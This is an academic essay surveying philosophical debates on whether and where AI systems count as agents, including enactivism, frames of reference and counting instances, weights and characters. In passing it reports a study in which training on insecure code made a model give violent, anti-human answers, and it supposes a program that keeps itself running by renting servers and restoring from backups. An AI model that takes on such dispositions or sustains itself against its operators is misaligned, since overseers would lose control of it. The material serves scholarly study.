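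Her answer about computers began with GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. *Inside the Mind of an AI* (Hayles, 2022) compares how GPT-3 learned language with how a child does. A child hears "cup" while somebody lifts a cup to his mouth, so he connects the word with a movement, a feeling and a person. GPT-3 connected "tree" only with other words, such as "bark", "leaves" and "roots". Hayles therefore credits language models with a conceptual world but not a bodily one. She told Damiani that they produce human language without needing to breathe, although breathing and speaking are part of how words affect people's emotions.

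In 2022 she expected the missing world to show up as "a systemic fragility of reference", usually within a couple of paragraphs. In her example, GPT-3 denied being self-aware or conscious, then explained that it was only responding "to defend my honor". Current models can write at much greater length without such slips, so they are no longer good evidence for her view. The contrast with the child doesn't depend on the slips, but it is less sharp for models that learn from images and sound as well as text.

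Hayles has since made stronger claims. She argues that ChatGPT's texts are more than predictions of the next word, and tests this by asking it to interpret Henry James's ambiguous story *The Figure in the Carpet*. In the podcast interview she said that language models can see the human umwelt "from the outside", and that no earlier technology could. That seems doubtful, since the models were trained mostly on what humans wrote. Their output may reveal things about human life that people have missed, but it still starts from people's own view of it.

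### Does a program interpret anything?

Cayley, in *Literary Texts as Cognitive Codependents*, denies that such programs interpret anything. He writes literature with computers, and Hayles has discussed his work. They disagree, for example, about *Taroko Gorge*, a program by Nick Montfort that makes lines of verse by fitting randomly selected words, such as "slopes" and "crags", into slots. Hayles admitted in 2018 that the program does not understand the words, but claimed that the computer still has beliefs, desires and intentions, such as the intention to carry out its commands. Cayley answers that it "knows" only what Montfort designed or found ready-made in the programming language.

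Cayley is right about the poem program. It also fails Hayles's later test, since it neither anticipates nor learns. Hayles may now agree with Cayley, because according to the podcast's summary, she treats deterministic mechanisms as noncognitive. Language models are a harder case, because nobody wrote down the patterns of grammar and argument they acquired in training.

Cayley makes a more general argument that also covers them. He says that text inside a computer is a formal pattern that the machine transforms by formal rules. It looks like language on a screen, but it means something only when a person reads it. A language model doesn't even work with words, but with tokens, which are often fragments of words. In his view, people who write with these systems depend on them but don't form a thinking assemblage with them.

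Hayles could reply that neurons don't work with words either. They respond to chemicals and voltages, yet people understand what they read, so a process can lack meaning at one level of description and still be part of understanding. Cayley would answer that bodies make a difference, because he thinks human language draws on the feelings of creatures whose world can nourish or threaten them, and a program has nothing comparable at stake. This is a better argument than the one about formal rules, and Hayles accepts part of it when she says that the models lack a bodily world. Enactivists, who tie the mind to the activity of a living body, use a similar point as a test of agency. Cayley leaves a little room for Hayles's view, saying that if digital operations are cognitive at all, they are "considerably impoverished" compared with biological ones.

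### Is AI a special case?

In *Towards a Posthumanist Critique of Large Language Models*, Celis Bueno and Markelj (2024) prefer not to start from what the model understands. They criticise the linguist Emily Bender, who with several colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots" in 2021 because they string words together by probability. Bender holds that understanding language means grasping what a speaker intends to communicate, which requires connecting words with the world outside them. She fears that treating machines as speakers will lead people to deny other people's humanity. Celis Bueno and Markelj find her view too centred on humans, and cite Hayles's reply that parrots and language models also have cognitive capabilities.

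That reply misses Bender's argument, which is about how words connect with the world, not how clever parrots are. Hayles's own example of the tree makes much the same point.

Celis Bueno and Markelj propose "machinic agency", an idea they take from Deleuze and Guattari. This agency lies in the connections between humans and nonhumans and belongs to neither alone. When a student uses a chatbot to draft a letter, the student, the developers, the moderators, the training data, the servers and the cooling water all contribute, and they "co-exist on a horizontal ontological plane". For Celis Bueno and Markelj, AI isn't an exception, because people have always become what they are by using technology, including writing. Their account usefully includes workers and owners whom a discussion of the model alone would omit, and they insist on asking who has power over the connections. But they give little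 weight to the difference between the model and the cooling water, even though only the model changes the wording when the student asks for a politer letter.

*Humanism strikes back?* (2025) argues that posthumanists have embraced AI too readily because it unsettles humanist ideas. It distinguishes "technical self-development", which happens without human supervision, from "post-dualist self-development", a term that recalls Braidotti's self-organising matter. It calls the technical kind "ontologically discrete from other forms of material agency", and argues that posthumanists who overlook this may end up promoting technologies that strengthen the human-centred outlook they oppose.

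This is partly right. Mould spreads across a wall without anyone having given it a target, whereas a company chooses what a model's training will reward, even if nobody supervises the individual steps. But the contrast makes "unsupervised" a matter of degree. It also suggests that the model differs from mould partly in having a human purpose behind it, which is true of a photocopier too.

Leif Weatherby, a scholar of German literature, thinks AI is special for another reason. According to Manley, who interviewed him, Weatherby's book *Language Machines* (2025) argues that language models have separated language from cognition. If that is right, a good reading of Henry James isn't enough for Hayles to show that a model is cognitive, and Bender can't assume that text produced without a mind isn't language.

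### Moral standing from relations

Some posthumanists ask instead how people should treat AI systems. Philosophers usually base moral standing on a property such as the capacity to suffer. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (Pasandi and Pasandi, 2026) argues that nobody can verify such properties in a computer, and proposes basing moral consideration on relationships. It draws on Barad's claim that relations come before the things they relate, and on novels such as Kazuo Ishiguro's *Klara and the Sun*, whose readers come to care about a robot without learning whether she is conscious. The paper doesn't claim that any current AI system is conscious.

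Their framework has four tiers:

| Tier | Relationship | Example | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Tool use | Calculator | Ordinary duties of designers to users |
| 1 | The system adapts to the user | Recommendation algorithm | Telling the user how it adapts |
| 2 | The user forms an emotional bond | Chatbot with memory and emotional mirroring | Designers answer for the effects of these features |
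| 3 | Deep bond with a companion | Replika | "Graduated moral consideration" |

Pasandi and Pasandi apply this to Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who declared in 2022, after months of conversation with the company's LaMDA model, that it was sentient. Google denied this and later fired him for breaking its policies. Pasandi and Pasandi place the case in tier 2 and say that both sides asked the wrong question. They argue that an assessment during development would have shown that features meant to make LaMDA engaging could also lead people to attribute an inner life to it.

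That is sensible advice, but it concerns Lemoine's interests, not LaMDA's. Pasandi and Pasandi justify tier 3 by the unequal power between a system designed to produce attachment and a user who feels it, which is likewise a reason to protect the user. If the system had standing because of the relationship, an AI that could suffer but nobody talked to would have none, and a company could raise its chatbot's standing by making lonely people more attached to it. Pasandi and Pasandi could answer that a higher tier mainly gives the company more duties. Their framework would then be a good basis for consumer protection, but it would leave open whether anyone can wrong a machine.

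They also still rely partly on the system's own properties. They say consideration should be proportional to a system's capacity to reflect, connect, respond adaptively and sustain a relationship, at least in its outward performance. These capacities are easier to observe than consciousness.

### Who is in control?

In the *Noema* magazine essay *We Are Already Post-Human*, Gardels (2026) presents Hayles's view to general readers. Gardels explains that people have always depended on other living things, such as their gut bacteria, and now depend on computers as well. If the computers failed, advanced societies couldn't transport food, fly aeroplanes or run a stock market. Hayles calls this condition "distributed cognition and distributed decision-making", and Gardels thinks it puts humanity partway to the Singularity, the full fusion of humans with intelligent machines.

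Gardels attributes the claim in his title to Hayles, although she has elsewhere called it a gross simplification. Dependence also doesn't show that decisions are shared. A city can't survive without its reservoir, but the water doesn't help govern it. Hayles's distinction between cognizers and material forces is meant to mark this difference. She doesn't seem to apply it very strictly, though, in a remark Gardels quotes that counts microwaves among the computational media people live in symbiosis with.

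Gardels adds that the fusion of humans with machines makes it unclear who or what is in control. Sometimes it does, but people can often find out. When two airliners come too close, an onboard program may issue an instruction to climb while an air traffic controller tells the pilots to descend. Investigators can establish what the program detected, what the controller could see on his screen and which instruction the pilots followed, much as Suchman did with her columns at the photocopier.

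## Where an artificial agent begins and ends, 2004 to 2026

An investigator can say what an airliner's onboard program did because everybody agrees which box on the aircraft contains it. Software that learns, calls other programs and runs on many machines rarely has such a clear boundary, and people also disagree about which software is an agent. Some philosophers and computer scientists say the answer depends on how an observer describes the system. Others look for a boundary that the system itself maintains.

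### Levels of abstraction

The philosopher Luciano Floridi and the computer scientist J. W. Sanders gave an influential observer-dependent answer. Their 2004 paper, *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, holds that something is an agent only at a "level of abstraction", a chosen set of features to observe. Their companion paper, *Levellism and the Method of Abstraction*, illustrates such levels with wine. A taster, a buyer and a cellar manager each track different features, such as flavour, price or the number of bottles left. None of these lists is the one true description, but a buyer with only the taster's list can't tell what to pay.

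A system is an agent at a given level of abstraction if it is interactive, autonomous and adaptable. An interactive system changes its state in response to a stimulus, an autonomous one can also change its state without a stimulus, and an adaptable one can change the rules by which it changes state. A stone meets none of these conditions for someone who watches it for ten seconds from ten metres away. Over a longer period it is at least interactive, because it absorbs heat by day and gives it off at night.

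Floridi and Sanders also discuss a machine that learns to play noughts and crosses. Donald Michie, a British computer scientist, built one in the early 1960s out of about 300 matchboxes. Each box stood for a position and held coloured beads for the possible moves. An operator found the box for the current position, drew a bead at random and made that move. The operator removed the beads the machine had played when it lost, and added more beads of the same colours when it won, which made those moves more likely in future games.

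Someone who watches a single game sees a player whose rules for choosing moves stay the same, so the machine isn't adaptable and doesn't count as an agent. Someone who watches a hundred games sees it improve, and at that level it is an agent. If that observer also looks inside the boxes, they find that one unchanging rule for adding and removing beads covers every game, and the machine is a mere mechanism again. Floridi and Sanders say the same of learning software in general, which looks like an agent to a customer who can't see the code but like a system that only follows rules to a programmer who can.

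This makes ignorance a requirement for agency. If a neuroscientist discovered the exact rule by which a rat's brain changes as it learns a maze, that would explain how the rat adapts but give no reason to deny that it does.

A language model raises the same difficulty. Its weights usually stay fixed while people use it, so someone who can see the weights may say that its rules never change. But a user can teach it the rules of an invented card game, and it will play by them for the rest of the conversation.

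Floridi and Sanders also say that such systems can be moral agents without having free will, mental states or responsibility. They define morality as a threshold on what an observer can measure. A program that controls an insulin pump might be good if it never exceeds a safe dose and evil if it ever does. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) uses the same levels of abstraction to show how human moral agents differ from computers.

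Floridi has more recently described language models as agents without intelligence. Maud van Lier, in *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, doubts both that they are agents and that they lack intelligence. She prefers a narrower sense of "agent", in which some things must be "up to" the agent. Whether a patient gets the usual dose today can be up to a nurse, but it is much less clear that anything is up to the pump that delivers it.

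### Systems that draw their own boundary

Five years after Floridi and Sanders, the enactivists Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde proposed in *Defining Agency* (2009) a test that doesn't rely on an observer. They argue that leaving the boundary to an observer leads to an infinite regress, because the observer is also an agent and needs another observer to mark her off from her surroundings. They conclude that an agent must distinguish itself from its environment, and call this condition individuality. A bacterium meets it by producing and repairing the membrane that encloses it. A "workplace" made up of a desk, a lamp and a computer does not, because it is a unit only when it suits somebody to group them.

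An agent must also be the source of its activity, a condition they call interactional asymmetry. It is hard to say exactly what this means. An agent needn't supply the energy for what it does, since a gliding bird lets the wind carry it. Nor is it enough to look at what causes most of the movement, because gravity and air affect a diver in much the same way as someone who has fallen off the cliff. The difference is that the diver changed the conditions of her own movement by jumping. Barandiaran and colleagues express this in three equations, slightly simplified here:

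dS/dt = F(S, E)

dE/dt = G(S, E)

Δp = H(S)

S is the state of the agent and E the state of its environment. How each changes depends on both, so these two equations don't show which is the agent. The agent is the one whose state changes p for a limited time. Here p is one of the conditions under which the two interact, such as whether the diver has ground beneath her feet.

The remaining condition is normativity, which means that an agent can succeed or fail by some standard. A planet, by contrast, can't fail to follow the law of gravity. The tremors of someone with Parkinson's disease come from her own body, but they aren't actions because they serve no goal. Barandiaran and colleagues insist that the standard must be the agent's own, as staying alive is for a bacterium, rather than one an observer applies.

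| Case | Individual? | Source of the activity? | Own norm? | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Person having a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

They don't restrict agency to living things, and an agent's norms needn't concern survival. People also act to preserve the habits and commitments that make them who they are. A hunger striker's refusal to eat can therefore be an action even if it kills her.

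### What language models lack

In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) apply these conditions to language models such as those behind ChatGPT. They find that the models completely fail the individuality and normativity conditions and partly fail the asymmetry condition.

A language model doesn't meet the condition of individuality because engineers produce and maintain it, and its own activity leaves it unchanged. It is also hard to say whether the individual would be the text being processed, the fixed operations that transform the text, or the hardware, though the hardware works the same way whatever program it runs.

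A language model fails the normativity condition because its standards come from outside. During training, an algorithm compares the model's output with a target and adjusts the weights to reduce the error, but nothing is at stake for the model if the error stays large. Barandiaran and Almendros call its behaviour "purpose-structured", because it learned from texts that people wrote for purposes, and "purpose-bounded", because further training keeps its answers within limits that people find acceptable. As evidence that it has no purposes of its own, they say that a model never realises it has made a mistake unless someone prompts it to look. That evidence is weaker now that models trained to reason often correct themselves mid-answer. But the underlying argument doesn't depend on that evidence, because a system can find errors without caring about them, as a spellchecker does.

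The result on asymmetry is mixed. A model does nothing until it receives a prompt. But each word it writes becomes part of the input for the next word, so the model partly shapes its own later output. Engineers strengthen this effect by giving a model memory, tools, ways to plan and check its work, and other models to work with. Barandiaran and Almendros compare the model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and acts on notes he has left for himself.

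"Transforming Agency" describes ChatGPT as a "library-that-talks" rather than an ordinary tool, and argues that using it can produce "midtended" agency, which lies between intended and extended agency. A notebook extends someone's agency by storing what she has already decided. But suppose she begins a difficult letter to her brother, unsure what she wants to say, and the program suggests an apology. She realises that she does want to apologise, and sends it. The program has helped her form the intention as well as carry it out. Latour's gunman also acquired a new goal from what he was holding, but the gun didn't put the goal into words for him to accept or reject.

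### A process within human action

Someone impressed by such cases might doubt that the program is a separate thing. Noller (2025), in *4E cognition and the coevolution of human–AI interaction*, argues that we should understand language models as a process within human action, neither artificial agents nor mere tools. "4E" refers to theories on which thinking is embodied, embedded in surroundings, enacted through activity and extended into tools. For Noller, a model helps to constitute what a person does, rather than influencing an already complete agent from outside, because it works on language that people have produced and changes how they form and share purposes.

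This agrees with Barandiaran and Almendros that the model is not an autonomous agent, and it describes the letter to the brother well, but it has more difficulty with conflict. Noller acknowledges the criticism that companies design many digital systems to serve their own interests against those of their users. If a chatbot steers a shopper towards a worse product because its maker earns a commission, then to state her complaint she has to distinguish what she was trying to do from what the chatbot was built to do. Noller can accept that distinction, but then it matters less that both belong to one process.

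Programs that work unsupervised raise another difficulty. Suppose a manager asks an AI agent on Friday to keep a website running, and it restarts a failed server on Sunday while she is asleep. Her purpose explains the restart, but an employer's purpose also explains much of what a night watchman does, and he is still an agent. So serving someone's purpose doesn't show that a program is only part of that person's action.

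### Do tools change the verdict?

Barandiaran and Almendros thought it too early to say whether language models with tools could even behave as if they were genuine agents. These systems now carry out long tasks without anyone approving each step, so they often do behave that way, but Barandiaran and Almendros did not judge agency by behaviour alone.

Tools make the biggest difference to asymmetry. An agent that installs a program, runs it and reads the resulting error message has changed the conditions under which it receives its next input, much as the diver did by jumping. It still needs an initial request, but a human employee can be the source of her work even when someone else requested it.

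Tools do less to help an agent meet the normativity condition. An agent can test its own code and keep working until the code passes, so it can fail to meet a standard and respond to the failure. But the user or developer chose the standard, and the agent's existence doesn't depend on meeting it. Someone could build an agent whose existence did depend on meeting a standard, such as a program that earns money, rents the servers it runs on and restores itself from backups when a server fails. This program would help sustain itself, and an enactivist who doesn't restrict agency to living things would have to take it seriously as a possible agent. It would rely on hardware it didn't make, but animals also rely on things they don't make, such as oxygen.

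It is less clear what counts as one agent when several programs work together. *AgentFlow* (2026), which presents a way of analysing agent programs without running them, describes one agent that can search the web and pass its work to another, which can send emails. They share a memory, and every email needs approval before it goes out. The programmer has defined two agents, but they could also be counted as a single agent that searches and writes. On Rovane's account, two sisters who run a restaurant from one point of view can be one agent, and these programs share at least a memory and a request. *AgentFlow* points out that ordinary methods of tracing how one part of a program affects another can miss these connections, because the programmer sets them up through the agent framework and not as ordinary function calls. A further problem is which part of a single agent acts, for example its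 weights or one running copy.

Tool-using agents come closer than a bare language model to passing the enactive test, but they still fail it because they don't sustain themselves or set their own norms. They can, however, steer outcomes towards a goal, which is all that many machine-learning researchers mean by agency.

### Four choices behind every verdict

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) use "agency" in that broader sense in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*. Most of them work at Google DeepMind on reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and error from rewards. They adapt the enactive conditions into four: an agent has a boundary, is the source of its actions, has a goal, and adjusts what it does in pursuit of the goal. They argue that checking each condition requires a choice that the system itself doesn't settle, and the four choices together make up a reference frame.

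To discuss the agent's boundary, they borrow an example from Niels Bohr that resembles Bateson's blind man. Whether a stick counts as part of the person holding it depends on what she is doing. The same question arises for a learning program that uses a neural network, which processes information in layers. An engineer could count the whole network and its random number generator as part of the agent, or only the last few layers. That choice can change which strategy counts as best for the agent.

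Whether something is the source of its actions depends on which causes an observer includes. When a wrecking ball knocks down a wall, an observer who leaves out the ball and its operator might say that the wall acted by falling. Abel and colleagues cite research on finding agents in causal models, where the choice of variables can determine whether an agent is found.

It is hard to establish what goal a system has, because any behaviour fits some goal. One can say that a rock wants to roll downhill, or that it wants to convince everyone it is a rock. In reinforcement learning, a reward function scores each outcome. If every outcome scores zero, any behaviour maximises the reward. An observer needs a further principle, such as preferring simple or useful explanations, to rule such goals out.

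Whether a program adapts depends on what counts as a change. A program that follows a fixed table listing one action for each situation adapts if acting differently in different situations counts, but not if it has to start acting differently in the same situation.

Abel and colleagues present this as a philosophical argument and leave a mathematical definition of frames, and a proof, to later work. The argument has a gap because it weakens a requirement in its source. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde required an agent to define its own boundary and norms, whereas Abel and colleagues require only that it have them. The fact that an observer can draw a boundary in several places doesn't show that a bacterium's membrane is just one option among many, because the bacterium repairs the membrane and does nothing to maintain a line drawn a millimetre further out.

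The enactivists' regress argument doesn't refute Abel and colleagues, because it depends on the premise that a frame needs an observer to adopt it. But a program can be an agent relative to a given boundary and goal even if nobody has thought of them, just as a car has a speed relative to the moon even if nobody has calculated it.

### Frames and cuts

Barad also denies that boundaries are simply given, and also starts from Bohr. But a frame is part of a description, while in Barad's account a material arrangement makes the agential cut. An observer can change frames without touching the thermostat she is describing, but in Barad's account of light, changing the cut means rebuilding the apparatus. Abel and colleagues can also assume that the thermostat exists before anyone picks a frame, whereas for Barad no separate thing exists before the cut.

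Suppose a clerk approves each message the email program sends. An analyst can count the clerk as part of the agent or as part of its environment without changing which messages go out. But if the programmer deletes the approval requirement, that changes how the program works. It sends messages that nobody has read, and the clerk no longer has a part in sending them, however the analyst describes the agent.

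The claim that people draw boundaries in practice therefore fits software rather well. Whereas a bacterium makes its own boundary, engineers set most of an AI agent's boundary through passwords, permissions, shared memory and approval rules, and they can change it in an afternoon. This doesn't require Barad's wider theory, since the servers existed before anyone set the permissions.

### Is the choice arbitrary?

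Abel and colleagues call the choices in a frame arbitrary, but this may not mean that anyone can call anything an agent. In physics, where the term "reference frame" comes from, an answer can be relative to a frame and still be right or wrong within it. A passenger who walks forward at 5 kilometres an hour on a train doing 100 is moving at 5 relative to the train and 105 relative to the ground. Both figures are matters of fact, and a simple rule converts one into the other. Nobody has yet found such a rule for agency, so the comparison with physics is imperfect.

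Some frames are also better than others. Abel and colleagues mention the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that we should treat something as an agent when doing so is useful, and suggest that researchers could turn this into a rule for choosing frames by how well they predict or explain. Suppose one thermostat works and another is stuck at 20 degrees. While conditions are steady, "it is trying to keep the room at 20" may fit both, but if someone turns the dial to 23, only the working one follows. Treating the working thermostat as pursuing whatever temperature the dial shows lets us predict what it will do when the sun comes out or someone opens a window, whereas treating the broken one as having a goal predicts nothing more than knowing it is stuck.

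How useful it is to say a thermostat has a goal depends partly on what the observer already knows. An engineer with a complete wiring diagram might never need to mention a goal. However she describes it, a working thermostat still brings the room back to the set temperature after many different disturbances.

The worry is more serious when people have an interest in the answer. A company might advertise its product as an autonomous agent and then tell a court that it is only software following rules. On Floridi and Sanders's account, both descriptions could be correct at their own levels. But they also say that the choice of level determines which questions one can meaningfully ask and answer. If a customer wants to know whether the company could have stopped an email, the court needs a level that includes the approval settings and the people who could change them, because even a true description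 can't answer her question if it leaves those out.

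## Weights, instance or character: which of them acts

A court may establish who could have stopped an unwanted email without establishing which agent sent it. A company's product can run a single set of weights, the learned numbers that determine a language model's behaviour, in thousands of conversations at once. The model may also play one character with some customers and another with the rest. "The agent" could therefore mean the weights, the conversation, the character or the whole product.

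### One product, four counts

The weights are a file of numbers that does nothing until a computer runs it, though people often talk as if they were the agent, since a model has one name and one release date. A single running conversation, which philosophers call an instance, responds to events. It receives a message, produces an answer and, if it has tools, reads the result of one step before taking the next. The character is the personality that the model displays, such as that of a patient tutor. The whole system includes all of these, plus the tools, the stored memory and the people who operate it.

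Suppose a travel company runs a booking service on one set of weights. At noon it has 1,000 conversations open. In 600, the company has told the model to be Nora, a cautious planner who recommends insurance, and in the other 400 to be Felix, who hunts for bargains. The table shows how many agents there are under each criterion, and what happens if the company then changes a conversation. Each change is applied separately to the situation at noon. Copying means duplicating a transcript so that two conversations continue from it, and merging means splicing two transcripts into one and closing the originals.

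| What counts as one agent | At noon | Copy a conversation | Merge two | Delete one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set of weights | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Conversation | 1,000 | 1,001 | 999 | 999 |
| Character | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Whole system | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The number of characters can be unclear. If engineers splice one of Nora's conversations with one of Felix's, the result might behave like Nora, Felix or a third character.

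If the company copies the weights to a second data centre, it has two files but the same pattern of numbers, so anyone who takes "the weights" to mean the pattern still counts one. Engineers can also merge two related versions of a model by averaging their weights, which produces a third set. If the company has only one copy and deletes it, all 1,000 conversations stop, but the transcripts remain, and another model could read them and carry on as Nora and Felix.

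Companies often replace their models. If the travel company switches to a new model overnight, it has new weights but the same service, and the same two characters if the new model plays them well enough. Philosophers disagree about whether the company still has the same 1,000 conversational agents.

### Role play without an actor

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, argued that a chatbot is best understood as playing a part. If the text given to a language model begins by describing a helpful assistant, the model produces what such an assistant would say, because that is the most plausible continuation. As the conversation goes on, the user can draw it into quite different roles, such as a rejected lover or a rogue AI from science fiction.

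Shanahan and his co-authors think a language model keeps many possible characters open and narrows them down as it writes, whereas an actor usually knows who he is playing before he goes on stage. They compare this to a game of twenty questions. A person who says she has thought of an object has normally chosen one, but the chatbot only gives answers that fit its previous answers. If the player gives up, the chatbot names an object, and if the player asks it to generate that reply again, it may name a different one that fits just as well.

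They concede that designers can easily fix this, for example by letting the program write down its object in notes the player can't see. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, so they can do much the same. The game therefore shows something about a bare model that writes one word after another, but not about every system built with it.

They call the model, together with the procedure that picks each word, a simulator, and say it has "no agency of its own, not even in a degraded sense". In their view, the chatbot "acts, but it doesn't act *for itself*", although it can play a character who does. They admit that the distinction between acting for itself and playing such a character begins to look moot once the chatbot can send emails.

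Whether an AI character is a pretence does seem not to matter for goal-directed agency. If an actor playing a thief really steals a spectator's watch, people will blame the actor, whatever his character wanted. The role-play account identifies no such actor behind an AI character. Even so, when Felix books a flight, something compares the fares, detects that a payment has failed and tries another card. This process steers towards a goal whether or not Felix's enthusiasm for bargains is a pretence, and it happens within a particular conversation.

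Shanahan (2025), in *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being*, asks what the word "I" refers to when a language model uses it. If a chatbot that has made a mistake says "I am still learning", "I" can't refer to the current conversation, because the company would use the exchange only to train a later model. If the chatbot says "when I said I was happy, I was speaking figuratively", "I" refers to the current conversation, and the chatbot may reasonably deny having said something in another window. Shanahan concludes that nobody has to choose between the two uses.

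Shanahan argues that the self of one conversation would be very unlike a human self. It would start when the conversation starts, exist briefly during each reply and lie dormant in between. Users could edit it, copy it, combine it with another or restore an earlier version, because it consists of a transcript and a program. Shanahan thinks that each candidate for an underlying self disappears under close examination, and compares this to the Buddhist teaching that nothing exists independently.

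This is a sensible account of the pronoun, but it is less useful to an operator who has to stop a program. The operator can close one conversation, rewrite Felix's instructions or withdraw the weights, and only one of these may be enough. To choose, the operator has to find out whether the conversation, the instructions or the weights caused the problem, even if "I" never refers consistently to any one of them. Shanahan also excludes systems with tools or with memory that lasts between conversations, which are the ones operators most need to control.

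### Chalmers's threads

The philosopher David Chalmers gave a more definite answer in his 2025 paper *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*. He begins with the hundreds of emails he has received from people who believe that a new being gradually emerged from their long conversations with a chatbot. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (Congdon, 2025) quotes much of the argument that follows.

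Chalmers doesn't want his answer to depend on whether chatbots have minds, so he writes of "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires". A system has a quasi-belief if its behaviour makes sense when an observer interprets it as having that belief. By this standard, which he admits is low, a robot vacuum cleaner with a map quasi-believes that the flat has a certain shape and quasi-desires to cover it.

He then asks what has these states. As Beckmann and Butlin (2026) explain in *Where is the Mind?*, he rejects the weights because a model is an abstract function, doesn't change during a conversation, and behaves very differently in different conversations. The hardware isn't a good candidate either, because a server in New York may process a customer's first message, one in Texas her second and one in California her third, while each server also handles many other people's conversations.

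The agent could instead be the model as it runs in one conversation, wherever the computing happens, which Chalmers calls a virtual instance. But some products pass easy questions to a fast model and hard ones to a model that reasons at length, and he doesn't think the user is then talking to somebody new. So he prefers to identify the agent with a thread, a series of steps in which each receives the conversation history from the one before. The abstract of his Simons Foundation talk, *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, describes such agents as "virtual entities bound to conversation-based memory threads".

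On this view, the travel company's 1,000 agents survive the overnight change of model. Memory connects the stages of a thread, which is close to what Parfit thought mattered in survival. Copying a transcript divides the thread, as the operation Parfit imagined would have divided him.

Congdon, who is broadly sympathetic, doubts that threads hold together so well. One could switch between two models at every word, and he expects, though he hasn't tried it, that the result would still read as one coherent reply. He suggests that if threads exist at all, each lasts for a single word. That goes too far, because a unit that short couldn't carry out a task such as booking a flight. But his example does show that coherent text is weak evidence for a single agent.

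Congdon also asks what happens when a user tells the chatbot to act as a villain. The chatbot's quasi-beliefs may reverse at once, although the thread continues. Chalmers could say that the same agent has changed its mind or is pretending, as people sometimes do, but we can't tell which from the thread alone.

### What a conversation carries forward

The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks the persisting interlocutor a user seems to talk to is an illusion. According to Beckmann and Butlin, he argues that only the transcript and the similarity of the weights connect one step of a conversation to the next, which is far less than the memories, beliefs and character that connect a person from one day to the next.

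Beckmann and Butlin reply by describing the model's internal processing. As the model processes each token (a word or part of one), it stores numerical summaries that it can use when processing later ones. Llama 3 70B, a fairly small model by current standards, has 8 attention heads in each of its 80 layers. With 100 earlier tokens, its prediction at the 101st therefore draws on 8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000 links to stored summaries.

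Some of these links seem to carry plans. In an experiment by Lindsey and colleagues (2025), Claude had to write a line that rhymed with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". A pattern that stood for "rabbit" became active before Claude began the line, and it influenced the words leading up to the rhyme. So this model had settled on something in advance, which the chatbot in twenty questions failed to do.

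Suppose the company switches models halfway through the line. The new model can't use the stored summaries, so it reads the transcript from the beginning and makes its own. It might plan a different ending, such as "habit". Beckmann and Butlin conclude that the conversation then contains two successive minds, if it contains any. They prefer the virtual instance to Chalmers's thread, so on their view the travel company has 1,000 new agents in the morning.

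Beckmann and Butlin treat a change of server differently. The new server usually rebuilds the summaries from the transcript, but because the weights are the same, it recreates nearly identical ones, including the plan to end with "rabbit". The distinction is reasonable, but Birch could reply that if the weights and the transcript are enough to rebuild everything, the 64,000 links contain no information that those two lack. Beckmann and Butlin can still say that the stored plan is what guides the next word, as a person's intention guides her even if a very good neuroscientist could work it out from her past. That seems enough for goal-directed agency. Whether it is enough for a mind can't be settled from the wiring alone.

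### Characters with a mechanism behind them

Beckmann and Butlin think recent experiments give some characters a better claim to be counted as agents than they would have if the model were only improvising parts. In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 pieces of code with security holes. The model began to give violent and anti-human answers to questions unrelated to code, while a version trained on secure code did not. Later studies found directions in the model's internal activity that correspond to traits such as "evil". Researchers could bring out a trait by adding activity along its direction and suppress it by subtracting that activity.

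Lu and colleagues (2026) prompted three open models to play 275 roles, from analyst to ghost, and averaged each model's internal activity in each role. They then looked for the few dimensions on which these averages differed most. Four dimensions accounted for 70% of the variation in Gemma 2 27B, eight in Qwen 3 32B and 19 in Llama 3.3 70B. In all three models, the main dimension ran from roles that resemble the usual assistant, such as teacher and librarian, to roles such as ghost and demon.

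Beckmann and Butlin use these results to propose two new candidates. The first is the stretch of a conversation during which the model stays in one character. If a user pushes one of Nora's conversations into the "evil" character halfway through, the travel company has 1,001 agents. The second candidate is everything one model does in a given character, across all its conversations, which would raise the count from two to three.

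Even the count of two characters is doubtful. Nora and Felix are both helpful assistants, so they may lie very close together on the dimensions that Lu and her colleagues found. If so, they might be one character with two names, and marketing them separately wouldn't make them two. Both proposals also need characters to have fairly sharp and stable boundaries inside the model, and the evidence for this is still preliminary.

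A more basic problem with counting agents by character is that different systems can share one character, and a single system can keep going while its character changes. Loi (2026) makes this point in *This Is So Claude!*, which asks what people recognise when they say a passage sounds like Claude. His answer is a way of responding, comparable to the guitarist David Gilmour's style, which an experienced listener may recognise in a solo she has never heard and another musician can imitate. Loi therefore separates character from whatever has it. He does not claim to have shown that Claude has a stable character. To show that, he says, raters would need to recognise it in new passages without the brand name or the familiar phrases.

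If Loi is right, a character explains how an agent behaves but isn't the agent, just as two guitarists who both play like Gilmour are still two guitarists. But Loi also suggests that someone attached to an AI companion may care about its character even when nobody can say whether the program behind it is the same one.

### Do the preferences fit together?

Researchers have also tested whether a model's choices look like those of one agent. If someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea, no ranking fits all her choices. If she avoids such circles, an observer can often assign each outcome a number, called its utility, and predict that she will choose the higher one. Her attitude to risk should fit as well. For a gamble that yields A with probability *p* and otherwise B, the utility should be

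u(gamble) = *p* × u(A) + (1 − *p*) × u(B)

*Utility Engineering* (2025) applied this approach to language models. It elicited their preferences between outcomes, computed utilities from the answers and checked whether they had properties such as the one above. It reports that coherent value systems emerge as models get larger, and argues that these go beyond "simply parroting training biases".

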